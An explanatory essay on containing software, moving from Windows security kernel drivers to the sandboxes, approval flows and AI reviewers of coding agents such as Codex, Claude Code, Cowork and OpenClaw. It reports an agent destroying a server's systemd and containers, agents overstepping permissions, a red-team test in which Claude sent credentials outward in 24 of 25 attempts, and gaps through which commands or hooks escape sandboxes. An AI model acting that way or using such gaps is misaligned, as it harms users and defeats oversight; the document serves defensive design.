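Sophos had five kernel drivers on Windows in 2024, and Watkiss's account of them shows why so many companies wanted kernel access. When ransomware, which encrypts people's files and demands payment, tries to open a document, the main Sophos driver can suspend the operation until a Sophos service in user mode decides whether to allow it. User-mode programs could already receive reports of system activity through Event Tracing for Windows, but those reports do not pause the activity, so a product that relied on them might learn of the encryption only after it had begun.

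Security products also have to survive attempts to switch them off. Windows can protect their processes, but Microsoft gave that protection only to outside companies that supplied a kernel driver, loaded early in startup. Without this driver, a product could not register as the computer's antivirus program and take over from Microsoft's Defender.

Two more of the Sophos drivers intercepted network traffic, one to inspect it and the other to run the tunnel described earlier. The remaining driver looked for mass encryption of files.

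Watkiss proposed eight additions to Windows that might reduce the need for these drivers. They included ways to approve or block access to files, the registry and the network, and a way to stop unauthorized drivers from loading.

Other operating systems already had some of the interfaces that security software needs to work without a custom kernel driver. Sophos once scanned files on Linux with its own kernel driver, Talpa, and later moved to fanotify, a standard Linux interface. Linux distributions adopted fanotify at different times, so Sophos had to maintain both versions for a while. Apple introduced new security interfaces on Macs a year before requiring developers to use them.

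Linux also has eBPF, a way of loading small programs into the kernel after an automatic check that they are safe to run. Sophos uses it to observe activity. Watkiss doubted that a Windows version could support decisions to allow or block an action, because the safety check restricts these programs so much that they cannot even match patterns in text.

### Microsoft's way out of the kernel

After a one-day summit with security companies in September 2024, Microsoft promised new features that would let their products work outside the kernel, SecurityWeek's *Post-CrowdStrike Fallout* reported. Some of these companies were due to get a private preview of the result, the Windows endpoint security platform, in July 2025. Members of Microsoft's program for antivirus companies also had to commit to releasing updates gradually and watching for problems, according to SecurityWeek.

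The platform became generally available on Windows 11 on November 17, 2026. Microsoft's *What's next* explains that security products can now run in user mode and still be notified of relevant events and block them. The first release covers areas including files, processes, the registry and the Object Manager, which tracks the items programs have open.

The platform still runs security code in the kernel, through its own driver, wesp.sys, which a security researcher reverse-engineered (DbgMan (2026), in *WESP*). The driver contains no detections. A security product writes rules, and a Microsoft library in user mode compiles them for the driver. The driver compares events with the rules, notifies the product and can block process launches, registry changes and file opens. Windows also checks which programs may give the driver instructions.

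If a security product on this platform had CrowdStrike's bug in its user-mode code, the bug should crash only that product's process, not Windows. The computer would have less protection until the process restarted, but an administrator could repair it over the network.

Most products have not made the change yet. Microsoft lists Sophos Endpoint and Bitdefender's free antivirus program for the last quarter of 2026, and CrowdStrike's Falcon for the first quarter of 2027. Microsoft plans only a preview version of Defender for that quarter. ESET expects to make the change in February 2027, and SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI in the first half of that year.

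A company that adopts the platform can also keep its own driver. CrowdStrike's chief technology innovation officer, Alex Ionescu, called the platform a way to "augment the kernel-level protection Falcon customers already count on". If Falcon used both, its driver could still crash the computer. Bitdefender, by contrast, described the platform as an alternative foundation outside the kernel.

Less kernel access could make security products worse at protecting computers, according to ThreatDown's *Microsoft might kick security vendors out of the Windows kernel*. The first release gives this concern some support. Neither Microsoft's description nor DbgMan's list of events mentions network traffic, so a company that filters traffic in a driver, as Sophos did in 2024, would need to keep that driver or find another interface. Elastic Security Labs' *Windows Endpoint Security Platform*, an examination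 of the driver with a kernel debugger, also describes the platform's current limits. Microsoft could add the missing interfaces in later versions.

Competition is a more lasting concern. Microsoft sells Defender, and it now controls the interface that Defender's competitors will depend on. If Microsoft is slow to add an event that a competitor needs to detect a new attack, the competitor has to wait or go back to its own driver. Partners and regulators had pressed Microsoft not to make the change unilaterally, according to *Microsoft windows security kernel access features crowdstrike*.

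### What disappeared and what moved

Engineers have made progress in repairing the losses that arise when a program depends on running its own code in a privileged place. Printer drivers ran in the kernel because operating systems gave drivers access to hardware there, not because printing required it. MINIX 3 and DriverKit provide this access outside the kernel, so a faulty driver can no longer bring down the machine. The MINIX measurements showed a modest loss of speed.

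Some code must still run with full privileges, so part of the risk has moved to whoever writes it. A serious bug in wesp.sys could affect the customers of every security company that uses it, whereas a bug in Falcon's driver affected only CrowdStrike's customers. One shared component is probably still safer than many private ones, because Microsoft can concentrate its testing on a single driver. Swift and colleagues cite a study in which coding errors were seven times as frequent in Linux drivers as in the rest of the kernel, and they point out that no operating system maker can test every combination of extensions that people install.

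None of these repairs has eliminated outside effects. In April 2010, an update from the antivirus company McAfee mistook svchost.exe, an essential part of Windows XP, for a virus. The product quarantined the file, and computers around the world lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly. A product in user mode could make the same mistake through Microsoft's new platform, because the platform lets it block programs and files. If a security product or one of its rules causes trouble during startup, Windows has recovery mechanisms meant to restore the system. These may shorten such a failure, but any product that can stop harmful programs can also stop a necessary one by mistake.

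## Why agents fit badly into sandboxes made for ordinary applications

When OpenAI wanted a Windows sandbox for its coding agent, Codex, it rejected three isolation tools that Windows already had and built its own. A coding agent should be easy to isolate compared with a scanner driver or an antivirus product, because it rarely needs to run anything in the kernel. It reads source files, edits some of them, runs tests and perhaps downloads a library, and any program a user starts is allowed to do the same.

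### Depth, breadth and predictability

Programs differ in the depth, breadth and predictability of the access they need. Depth is how privileged the access is, from an ordinary user's rights to an administrator's rights or code in the kernel. Breadth is how many files, programs and network services the program must reach. Predictability is whether someone can list those resources before the program runs.

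A scanner driver needs deep access, but only to one kind of device, and its maker knows exactly what that device requires. MINIX 3 could therefore give each driver a short file listing everything it was allowed to use.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent why a shop's invoices show the wrong dates. The agent searches the project and runs its tests, which fail because a library is missing. To download it, the agent starts a package manager, which reads its settings from the developer's home folder and contacts a public website. The agent then reads the library's source code in another folder, finds that the project uses the library incorrectly, and changes two lines in the project.

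None of these steps needs administrator rights, but nobody could have listed them beforehand. The developer did not even know that a library was missing.

| Program | Depth | Breadth | Can someone list its needs beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar maker | User's rights | Narrow | Yes |
| Scanner driver | Kernel or direct hardware access | Narrow | Yes |
| Virus scanner | Kernel or a special security interface | Every file | Yes |
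| Coding agent | Mostly user's rights | Broad | Only partly |
| Agent that administers a server | Administrator's rights | Broad | Only partly |

A program's access can be broad and still predictable. A virus scanner needs every file on the computer, and its maker can write that down in one line. The agent that fixed the invoices used only a few things outside the project, but its access has to be broad because a boundary drawn before the task starts must allow for everything the agent might need.

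Some agents also need deep access to the system. Installing system software on a server or changing its network settings requires an administrator's rights, and an agent with those rights can usually also change the permissions and firewall rules meant to restrict it. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, an unverified account, the Codex user lasertiger complained that the agent had wrecked a Linux server's containers and systemd, the program that starts its services, at a cost of more than $10,000. Even a correct reboot has effects outside the agent's sandbox, because it stops every other program on the server.

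### Codex on Windows before the sandbox

Codex runs on the developer's computer, while its model runs in the cloud. By default, the commands Codex runs have all the developer's permissions.

In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* (OpenAI, May 2026), Wiesen recalls that Windows users had two poor options when he joined the Codex team in September 2025. They could approve nearly every command, including those that only read a file, or turn on Full Access mode, in which Codex ran everything without asking.

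Approving each command is less safe than it sounds. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, calls it "a terrible way to work" because it is slow and people soon approve requests without taking the time to understand them. He adds that many people give their agents full access and hope for the best.

macOS and Linux had the means for a middle course. Codex's default mode lets it read files almost anywhere, write only in its workspace (the folder it is working in) and use the internet only if the user allows it. The operating system has to enforce these limits. On a Mac, Codex uses a built-in mechanism called Seatbelt. On Linux it uses bubblewrap, which gives a process a restricted view of the file system, and seccomp, which limits the system calls a process can make. Wiesen found nothing in Windows that did the whole job, though Microsoft now offers MXC, a containment system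 that Unsloth, another AI tool, uses on Windows.

### The Windows tools that OpenAI rejected

AppContainer, the sandbox behind MSIX's strictest setting, suits an app whose developer knows from the start what it needs to access. Codex, by contrast, starts command shells, package managers, Python, Git and any other program the model chooses. Wiesen concluded that AppContainer offered strong isolation, but for a much narrower class of work.

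AppContainer lacked an interface for granting access as a task unfolds. Flatpak's file portal does this for a photo editor, but the approach would be hard to apply to Codex because Git and Python have no code for opening files through a portal. They try to open a file directly and fail if the kernel denies access. OpenAI may still have used part of AppContainer at some stage, since its undated documentation page *Sandboxing* describes an experimental Windows sandbox that relied on an AppContainer profile.

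Windows Sandbox is a virtual machine that opens a fresh Windows desktop and discards everything in it when the session ends. It can run far more kinds of software than AppContainer, but the developer's project and installed tools are outside it. Someone would have to set up the tools again inside the virtual machine and connect it to the project. Windows Home does not include Windows Sandbox, which ruled it out for many customers.

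The absent tools are an example of a missing interface, because a better connection between the virtual machine and its host could supply them. The edits to the project are an outside effect, so even a well-connected virtual machine could not protect the source files from a bad edit.

Willison's prototypes suggest that a virtual machine can still suit many coding tasks. The agent stays on the Mac and sends its commands to a separate Linux machine, which can see only the folders the user connects. Claude Code and Codex both work this way. But the commands run with Linux tools instead of the Mac's own, so a developer could not use this setup to build and test a Mac app.

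The third candidate was Mandatory Integrity Control, a Windows feature that gives processes and files integrity levels, such as low, medium and high, and stops a process from writing to anything above its own level. OpenAI could have run Codex at the low level and marked the workspace as low too. Codex could then have written there and almost nowhere else, and the setup would not have needed an administrator.

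Once the workspace was marked low integrity, any other low-integrity process on the computer could also have changed the developer's source code. Codex's task does not require other programs to have that access, so the problem was again a missing interface. Integrity levels offer no way to grant access to only one program.

### Two checks on every write

OpenAI's first design solved that problem with an artificial identity. Windows represents each user and group by a security identifier, or SID, and each file and folder has a list of which identifiers may read, change or run it. An identifier does not have to belong to a real person, so Codex's setup creates one called "sandbox-write" that nothing else on the computer uses. The setup gives it permission to change the workspace and any other folders the user has chosen.

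Each Windows process also carries a token, which records whose identity and privileges it has. Codex gives its commands a write-restricted token, which makes Windows check every write twice:

1. The user that the process runs as must have permission to write to the file.
2. At least one identifier on a second list, stored in the token, must have permission too.

The second list contains sandbox-write, the identifier of the current login session, and Everyone, a group that covers all the computer's users.

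For example, if a command tries to change a source file in the workspace, the write succeeds because both the developer and sandbox-write have permission. If the command tries to change a letter in the Documents folder, the first check passes, but Windows normally refuses the write because nothing on the second list has permission there. The artificial identifier never lets a command change a file that the developer could not.

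Setup also makes a few folders inside the workspace read-only. One is .git, where Git stores the project's history. Git can run scripts kept in that folder, so a command that could write to it might plant a script that would later run outside the sandbox. But Git also writes to the folder whenever it records a new version, so Codex cannot record one from inside the sandbox and has to ask for permission.

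The Everyone entry leaves a gap because it lets Codex's commands write to any folder that another program has made writable by everyone. According to *Windows*, OpenAI's documentation for Codex on that system, Codex warns about such folders, but the user has to correct their permissions.

### Why blocking the network took two more users

The first design needed no administrator rights, which kept setup simple but ruled out using Windows Firewall. OpenAI instead changed the settings that developer tools normally read before connecting to the internet, so that Git and package managers would fail to connect and Codex would have to ask for approval.

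These settings stopped much ordinary traffic, but Windows did not enforce them. A program could ignore them and open its own connection. Malicious code would do so on purpose, and many harmless programs do so because they have their own networking code. Wiesen considered the weakness serious enough to justify a redesign. Because Codex's commands can read so many files, a reliable network block is the main thing stopping a hostile command from sending them to an attacker.

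OpenAI therefore gave up on avoiding administrator's rights and turned to the firewall. But it could not write a rule that matched only the commands Codex had started:

- A rule for the Codex program would not cover Git or Python when Codex started them.
- A rule for Python would also block the developer's own Python programs.
- A rule for the developer's account would block everything else the developer ran.
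- The firewall could not match the sandbox-write identifier, because it is not the account that a process runs under.

The solution was to run the agent's commands under separate accounts. Setup now creates two local Windows users, CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline, and the firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from the first. The developer's own programs run under a different account, so they keep their normal network access.

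Windows does not normally let one user read another's home folder, so even simple commands would have failed when run as separate sandbox users. Setup therefore also gives these users permission to read the developer's home folder and the main folders for Windows and installed programs. Changing permissions on so many files can take a long time, so Codex does it in the background while the developer starts work.

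When the model asks to run a project's tests, four things now happen:

1. The harness, running as the developer, starts a small program called the command runner as one of the sandbox users.
2. The command runner creates a write-restricted token from its own token.
3. It starts the tests with that token.
4. Windows applies the two write checks and any firewall rule to the tests and to every process they start.

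The harness needs a separate command runner because on Windows it could not reliably start a restricted process as a different user. The runner is already running as the sandbox user, so it can start the restricted process.

### What the sandbox needs in order to work

Most of Codex's commands need only an ordinary user's rights, but setting up a sandbox that confines them properly requires administrator rights.

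This matters most on company computers. An employer's policies may forbid new user accounts or firewall changes, or stop the sandbox users from starting commands. OpenAI advises affected users to ask their IT department for help and use the first design in the meantime, so a carefully restricted laptop can end up with the weaker network protection.

Windows users can also run Codex inside Windows Subsystem for Linux 2, a Linux environment on Windows, where it uses the Linux sandbox. OpenAI recommends this when neither native design works. Projects are best kept in the Linux part of the disk, because reaching files in the Windows part can be slower.

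Running an agent in a container can break the agent's own sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that Codex's Linux sandbox may fail inside a container because the container can block the system operations that bubblewrap and seccomp rely on. It suggests turning off Codex's sandbox and relying on the container for isolation. A malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex credentials, so OpenAI recommends this setup only for trusted projects.

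The Windows design is also slow to adjust. On a Mac, Codex can change its limits by generating a different set of Seatbelt rules. On Windows, file limits are permissions attached to real folders, so changing them can require a long operation across the whole workspace.

### Wide read access

OpenAI meant Codex's commands to be able to read whatever the developer can, which is the largest opening in the final design. The readable files may include tax returns, private photographs and passwords. Any one task needs almost none of this access, but OpenAI allowed it because developer tools read settings and libraries from many places, and a stricter boundary would keep breaking them.

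By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read most of the machine, including credential files, according to Claude Code Docs' *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*.

A command without network access cannot send a password it reads to a website. But the harness returns the command's output to the model, so a password that the command prints still reaches OpenAI's servers. If the developer later allows unrestricted network access, a command can read a file and send it anywhere.

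Like the calendar maker's sandbox, Codex's boundary can be too restrictive and too permissive at the same time. Setup opens a best-effort list of folders for reading, but commands fail when they need a folder that isn't on it. The user can add a folder for the rest of the session.

Willison's design limits reading much more tightly, since commands can read only the folders that the user has connected. It also keeps secret keys out of the sandbox. A proxy, a program that relays network traffic, adds the key to a request after the request has left the Linux machine, so a command can use an online service without having access to the key. This proxy is a broker, and it removes some excess access while barely hindering the task. But the user still has to work out which folders the agent will need.

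The workspace remains exposed because the agent's job is to change it. Codex reduces this risk by recommending its normal mode only for folders under version control, and read-only mode for others. Developers can use Git's history to undo bad edits to files it has recorded, and sandboxed commands cannot alter that history. Edits are easier to undo than most effects outside the workspace, which may be one reason coding was an early use for agents.

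### Asking at the boundary

Nobody can list an agent's needs in advance, so Codex can ask for some permissions when it needs them. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that Codex works without asking as long as it stays within the boundary, and requests approval when a task needs to go beyond it. In the invoice example, the agent could search the project and run its tests freely, then ask for network access when it had to download the missing library, so the developer could see why it needed the network.

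This leaves far fewer requests than approving every command, but a tired developer can still approve a bad one. Codex can send these requests to a second AI agent instead, which looks for signs that an action would leak data, search for credentials, weaken security or destroy something. The second agent refuses the most dangerous actions, and if the review fails or takes too long, Codex blocks the action. Willison thinks such reviews appear to work well, but points out that, unlike a sandbox, they depend on a model judging each action correctly.

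A user can also limit network access by turning on a proxy that allows only chosen domains, such as the site a project downloads its libraries from. Without the proxy, turning on the network gives commands unrestricted access to the internet.

The cloud version of Codex, which runs in containers hosted by OpenAI, handles predictable needs before the agent starts work. During setup, it can use the network to install the software the project is known to require, and it has access to any secret keys the user has supplied. It then removes the keys and starts the agent, by default with no internet access. This works well if the list of software is complete, but an agent that discovers a missing library halfway through can't download it unless the user has allowed internet access for that environment.

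OpenAI has kept the same basic approach. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, November 18, 2026) describes a sandbox that enforces user-controlled limits on file and network access on macOS, Linux and Windows. Users can also run other software in it, such as an MCP server. Bolin presents the sandbox as one of several layers of defense, with the model's training and alignment as the foundation. OpenAI built it so that Codex could work in the user's existing environment, a requirement that had counted against Windows Sandbox.

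The company is still fixing weaknesses in the sandbox. On Linux, Codex could use a copy of bubblewrap, the tool that builds the sandbox, from a folder that other programs could change, which might have let a hostile program tamper with it. An October update closed this gap, according to Windows Forum's *Codex CLI 0.162.0 Hardens Linux Sandbox and Fixes Windows PowerShell Issues* (2026).

Permission requests at the sandbox boundary also require someone to be there to answer. For long-running agents, OpenAI combines the Codex sandbox with automatic review, a separate identity for each agent, monitoring, and trusted services that control the agents from outside.

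## What agent products gave up for containment, and what they left outside

Anthropic runs its Claude AI models behind three different boundaries, depending on the product. On claude.ai, code that Claude writes runs in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code works on the user's computer and can run its commands in a sandbox there. Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, runs its commands in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes the three designs and the parts that the company later moved back outside the boundaries.

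Willison (2026), in a short comment titled *How we contain Claude across products*, complained that makers of sandboxing products rarely document them thoroughly, and praised Anthropic's article of the same title as an exception. However, the article's figures are Anthropic's own data about its own products.

### Three products and their boundaries

When someone asks claude.ai to turn a spreadsheet into a chart, Claude writes a program and runs it in a container that lasts only for that session. The container uses gVisor, a layer that handles most of the program's system calls itself, so the program has little direct contact with the server's kernel. Because the code doesn't run on the user's computer, Claude cannot tidy the user's Documents folder, but the user has no commands to approve either. And because the container is temporary, Claude cannot return to a half-finished workspace the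 next day. The main danger is to Anthropic, which has to protect its servers from the code and its customers from one another.

The container gives less protection to accounts that the user has linked to Claude through connectors, which give Claude access to services such as GitHub, because Claude's actions there take effect in the real account.

Claude Code is of limited use without access to the user's files, command line and network. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic relied on most users being developers, who can read commands and recognize the ones that delete things. Within weeks it saw approval fatigue, with people paying less attention to each request as they approved more of them. Anthropic then added a sandbox based on the same macOS and Linux mechanisms that Codex uses. Commands in the sandbox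 can read files and change those in the workspace, but have no network access by default. Users have to judge only the requests that go beyond those limits.

Cowork's users are less likely to understand such requests. Anthropic's example is a one-line command that deletes every file ending in ".tmp" in a folder and its subfolders. A developer can check whether that is safe, but an accountant should not have to. Cowork's boundary therefore does not depend on anyone approving commands. On the host, the virtual machine can access only the workspace folder that the user selects and Claude's settings folder. Passwords and keys stay in the host's keychain, a protected store that the virtual machine cannot open.

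Cowork can connect a folder with read-only access, with read and write access, or with read and write access but no deletion. The last option limits the harm an agent can do outside its isolated environment but doesn't eliminate it, since an agent that can rewrite a contract can still ruin it.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code with its sandbox on | Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | Uploaded files and connected services | Most files for reading, the workspace for writing | The connected folder, approved network addresses and connected services |
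| What it cannot do | Work on the user's own files or keep a workspace between sessions | Let commands write elsewhere or use the network without permission | Let commands see other files and programs on the computer |
| What the user must judge | Which services to connect | Commands that need to leave the sandbox | Which folder and services to connect |
| What is exposed | Anthropic's servers and connected accounts | The workspace, and readable secrets if the network is open | The connected folder and accounts |

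Users can also misjudge a request because someone has deceived them. In an internal test in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a prepared prompt. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to read a file of cloud-service credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Its training and filters did little to prevent this, because the instruction came from the user and looked like routine work. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access work in such a case. Under the Claude Code sandbox's default settings, a command could still have read that file, so the network block would have been the only obstacle.

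### Why fewer interruptions count as a gain

Anthropic's usage data showed that people approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything, and the high rate does not prove that users were careless. The sandbox cut the number of requests by 84%, but Anthropic does not explain how it measured the reduction or whether the tasks were comparable.

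A sandbox removes some of an agent's access and lets it use the rest without asking for approval. For people who don't trust an agent with full access, the alternative is one that stops and waits for approval, which also limits what it can do. If it asks to run a test at midnight, it gets nothing done until somebody wakes up. Isolating a program like WinZip has no such benefit, because an installed copy already does everything its makers intended and a packaged copy can at best match it. The same would be true of an agent that already had full access and needed no approvals.

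OpenAI's figures for Codex show how much work can fit inside such a boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside its sandbox. The other 720 had to cross the boundary, and under manual approval each would have interrupted someone. Instead, a second AI agent reviewed them, approving 713 and rejecting 7. Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 of the rejected cases, and the other 3 stopped for a person. This fits OpenAI's overall figure of roughly 200 times fewer stops than under manual approval.

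Actions inside the sandbox need no review, but the reviewer has to judge every other action and sometimes gets one wrong. In tests on artificial cases, it blocked 90.3% of the actions in which Codex overstepped on its own, for example by weakening security or doing something irreversible. It blocked 99.3% of the prompt injections in three categories of attack. Claude Code has a similar reviewer, called auto mode. According to Anthropic, it wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of overeager ones, so the company treats it as an addition to a sandbox, not a replacement.

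A boundary that denies too much can also lead to more excess access than a looser one, because frequent interruptions can make people remove it. Trębacz and colleagues found that frustrated users switched to Full Access mode or wrote very broad exceptions. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox, and a Python command can do almost anything the user can. One person's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with its protections off.

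Without containment, an organization may not allow an agent at all. Lin (2026), in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, reports that IT departments in most organizations ban platforms such as OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read its owner's mail and run commands. Lin had an interest in this claim, having made it while announcing a product meant to change their minds, but Anthropic describes a similar change in its own offices. A year before its article, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. It now grants such access routinely. It says better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, and it uses containment to limit the damage from those that still occur.

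### What moved out of Cowork's virtual machine

Cowork's first version ran entirely inside the virtual machine, including the harness, which Anthropic calls the agent loop. This design had a security advantage over Claude Code's. Claude Code's harness runs outside the sandbox and decides whether to sandbox each command, so a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's click can cause a command to run unsandboxed. In Cowork, no component outside the virtual machine could make such an exception.

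The arrangement also meant that if the virtual machine failed to start, all of Cowork stopped working, and Claude could not help the user find out why. Anthropic therefore moved the harness to the host but kept running the agent's commands in the virtual machine. Now, when something goes wrong, Claude can still answer and help fix it.

Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still limits which files and network addresses the agent's code can reach. That is plausible for the code, but users now also depend on the harness, an ordinary program on their computer, to send every command to the right place.

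Local MCP servers, which run on the user's own computer, also moved to the host. They were harder to audit inside the virtual machine, and updates to it could break the software they relied on. Some could not have worked there at all because they had to communicate with programs on the host, such as a database. Anthropic now treats local MCP servers like other software that a user chooses to install, and lets administrators decide which ones to allow.

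Only the servers that needed the host lacked access. They could not read the database because no interface passed their queries through the boundary, though in principle Anthropic could have built a broker to do this. If the agent's task is to change records in the database, the change takes effect outside the virtual machine, and a broker could limit the edits but not prevent every bad one. The virtual machine gave the other servers and the harness enough access, but it was awkward to maintain and unreliable.

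Running a local MCP server outside an agent's sandbox is much like installing a scanner's driver on the host and packaging only the viewer. Both restore the lost function, but the isolated part can now send requests to software outside the boundary. The server is less dangerous than a driver in one respect, because it runs with the user's rights and a bug in it should not crash the kernel. It can still reach whatever files the user can.

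The MCP server is worse in another respect. An attacker generally has to find a bug to do harm through a scanner driver, but a database server may offer deletion as a normal operation. An agent misled by a prompt injection can then send a valid request to delete the customer records, and the server will carry it out. Limiting what the server can do is the better protection. Anthropic notes that an organization can use an agent far more widely if the agent can only read a database than if it can write to one in daily use.

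### Why security software could not see inside

Companies that tried Cowork asked why their endpoint detection and response (EDR) software could not inspect it. The host's kernel notifies EDR products such as CrowdStrike's Falcon when a program starts, opens a file or connects to the network.

Cowork runs commands on a separate kernel, in a virtual machine that isolates Claude and the host's programs from each other. When one command starts another there, the host's kernel is not involved, so the EDR product receives no notification. It detects only a running hypervisor process.

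A security product on the host cannot monitor events inside Cowork's virtual machine, just as a virus scanner inside a virtual machine cannot protect the host. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs of Cowork's events afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. Live monitoring is unavailable largely because an interface is missing, since the virtual machine could in principle report each event to the security product as it happens. The product would then have to rely on reports from inside the machine it is supposed to monitor.

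Codex avoids most of this problem because its commands run as ordinary processes on the host, where endpoint software can see them. According to *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), an endpoint alert about Codex can show that a process started or a file changed, but not why. Codex's own logs add the user's request, the approvals, the results of each tool call and the network proxy's decisions. Another AI agent compares the alert with these logs and gives its analysis to OpenAI's security team, which decides whether the activity was a mistake, an attack or normal work. A company that uses Cowork gets its logs, but no independent evidence from endpoint software to check them against.

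### What runs outside Claude Code's sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and on native Windows it is not available at all, according to Claude Code Docs. Windows users need the Linux environment WSL2 to have it. When somebody turns the sandbox on, it covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Much of what Claude Code does happens elsewhere:

- The tools that Claude Code has built in for reading and editing files, fetching web pages and searching the web follow separate permission rules. If a user blocks a folder in the sandbox's settings, the file-reading tool can still open it.
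- Local MCP servers run with the user's full access.
- So do hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain moments, and various helper programs, such as those that analyze code for errors.
- Mods, which add their own code to Claude Code, can read files, use the network and start programs without the sandbox.
- Most commands that the user types directly run outside it.
- So do commands on a list of exceptions, and commands that Claude retries without the sandbox after a failure.

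Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three vulnerabilities in which Claude Code ran or read something from a project before the user had agreed to trust it. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded someone else's project to review it, and the project included a settings file that defined a hook. Claude Code read the settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so the attacker's command in the hook ran immediately. Anthropic fixed all three vulnerabilities by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before processing a project's settings.

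The retry is a deliberate exception to the sandbox. According to the May 2026 version of Claude Code's documentation, when a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude examines the failure and may ask to run the command again outside the sandbox. The user has to approve, unless the permission settings already allow that command. An administrator can turn retries off. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it.

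Three kinds of software appear in that version as certain to fail inside the sandbox:

- Docker, which builds and runs containers.
- Watchman, which tells other tools when files change.
- Windows programs that someone starts from WSL2.

All three normally depend on something outside the sandbox. The docker command and Watchman each pass instructions to a background service. WSL2 hands Windows programs to Windows through a Unix socket, a local connection that the sandbox blocks. These are user-mode programs, and they fail for much the same reason as a packaged program that expects to find a service on the host.

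Some repairs give up more than others. A developer who uses Jest, a common testing tool, can turn off its use of Watchman and lose little. Docker is harder. Opening a socket to its service would restore the function, but the service can act on the whole host, so any command that could reach it could escape the sandbox. The suggested alternative is to put docker on the list of exceptions, which leaves the command itself outside the sandbox. Other tools need only a change of settings. Kubectl and Terraform, two programs for managing servers, may have to write to folders outside the project, and the user can allow access to those folders one at a time.

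OpenAI also makes exceptions to its internal rule that Codex must use a sandbox. It lets certain harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval, such as those that display proposed code changes on GitHub or show the state of running servers. Each exception covers a specific operation of a specific program, so it is narrower than allowing all of Python.

### Putting the whole agent inside

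Anthropic considers Claude Code's command sandbox insufficient on its own for fully unattended work. It recommends running the entire program inside a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime, a separate tool that is still a test version. The same boundary then restricts file tools, hooks and local MCP servers as well as shell commands.

Sandboxing the whole program requires more openings than sandboxing only its commands. The program must contact the company that runs the model, or the agent can't work. It also has to sign in and write to its own settings folder. Write access to that folder creates a new risk, because the agent might add a hook or an MCP server that will run without a sandbox the next time the user starts Claude Code normally. Anthropic therefore advises users to block writes to the files Claude Code loads these settings from. Even then, data can leave through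 a service the sandbox allows.

Anthropic also offers cloud sessions, in which Claude Code runs in a virtual machine that the company manages. The user's GitHub token, which grants access to their account, stays with a proxy outside the machine. The proxy gives the agent a more limited credential for its repository. It acts as a broker, like Flatpak's file portal, but for access to an online account. Cowork's virtual machine similarly receives a limited token for each session, which Anthropic can cancel without canceling the user's own token.

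### Keeping the agent outside

Willison considered both arrangements and chose to leave the agent on the Mac and send only its commands to a separate Linux machine. He calls this an external sandbox because it is outside the agent, though both can be on the same computer. He argues that an agent running inside its own sandbox can modify itself or its immediate surroundings, which leads to odd behavior. The hooks that a confined copy of Claude Code might leave behind are an example. A sandbox that contains only commands also has a clearer boundary, which is easier to audit.

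His tools come in three versions. One uses Apple's containers, and another uses Microsoft's Quicksand, which starts a virtual machine. The third simulates a whole computer in WebAssembly, a format for running programs safely inside other programs, and needs only Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript. All three accept the same form of commands, so a user can combine any of them with Claude Code, Codex or a simpler agent called Pi. The user chooses whether the sandbox can only read each connected folder or also write to it, and can see a log of the sandbox's network requests.

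Willison was thinking of cheaper models, including ones that run on a person's own computer. He thinks they make more mistakes and are easier to fool than the best models, and they may come without anything like auto mode or Codex's reviewer. Anthropic settled on nearly the same division in Cowork after trying the agent inside the virtual machine.

### Agents that keep running

Persistent agents are harder to divide because they stay active between tasks, answer messages from several people and keep the credentials for many services. OpenAI controls such agents partly through trusted services outside them. In OpenClaw, which the company uses internally, a trusted part controls an untrusted one.

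An administrator can set up OpenClaw with a trusted "gateway" that holds the credentials and manages conversations and permissions. The agent's commands then run elsewhere, in a sandbox or on a temporary cloud machine, without the gateway's permanent credentials. According to OpenClaw's documentation, putting the harness, the credentials and the command line together in one virtual machine protects the host but doesn't protect the credentials from the commands. Running all of Claude Code in a container with the keys to the user's accounts has the same problem.

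The separation is optional. OpenClaw's sandbox and command approvals are off by default because its developers assume that one person runs the agent and trusts it. Plugins, which add functions to OpenClaw, run inside the gateway's process with no sandbox, even in a carefully configured installation. Like a driver in the kernel, a plugin shares its host's memory and privileges, so a malicious one may be able to reach the credentials that the gateway was meant to protect. OpenClaw's main defenses are checks before installation and lists of permitted plugins. Its developers also warn that people who do not trust one another should use separate gateways.

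OpenClaw Enterprise, a platform for managing many such agents, began at OpenAI, which later gave it to the independent OpenClaw Foundation. According to Lin, it separates trusted from untrusted work and adds sandboxes, reviews by AI models and detailed permissions. In September 2026, organizations could use it for internal trials, but it had not yet been fully released.

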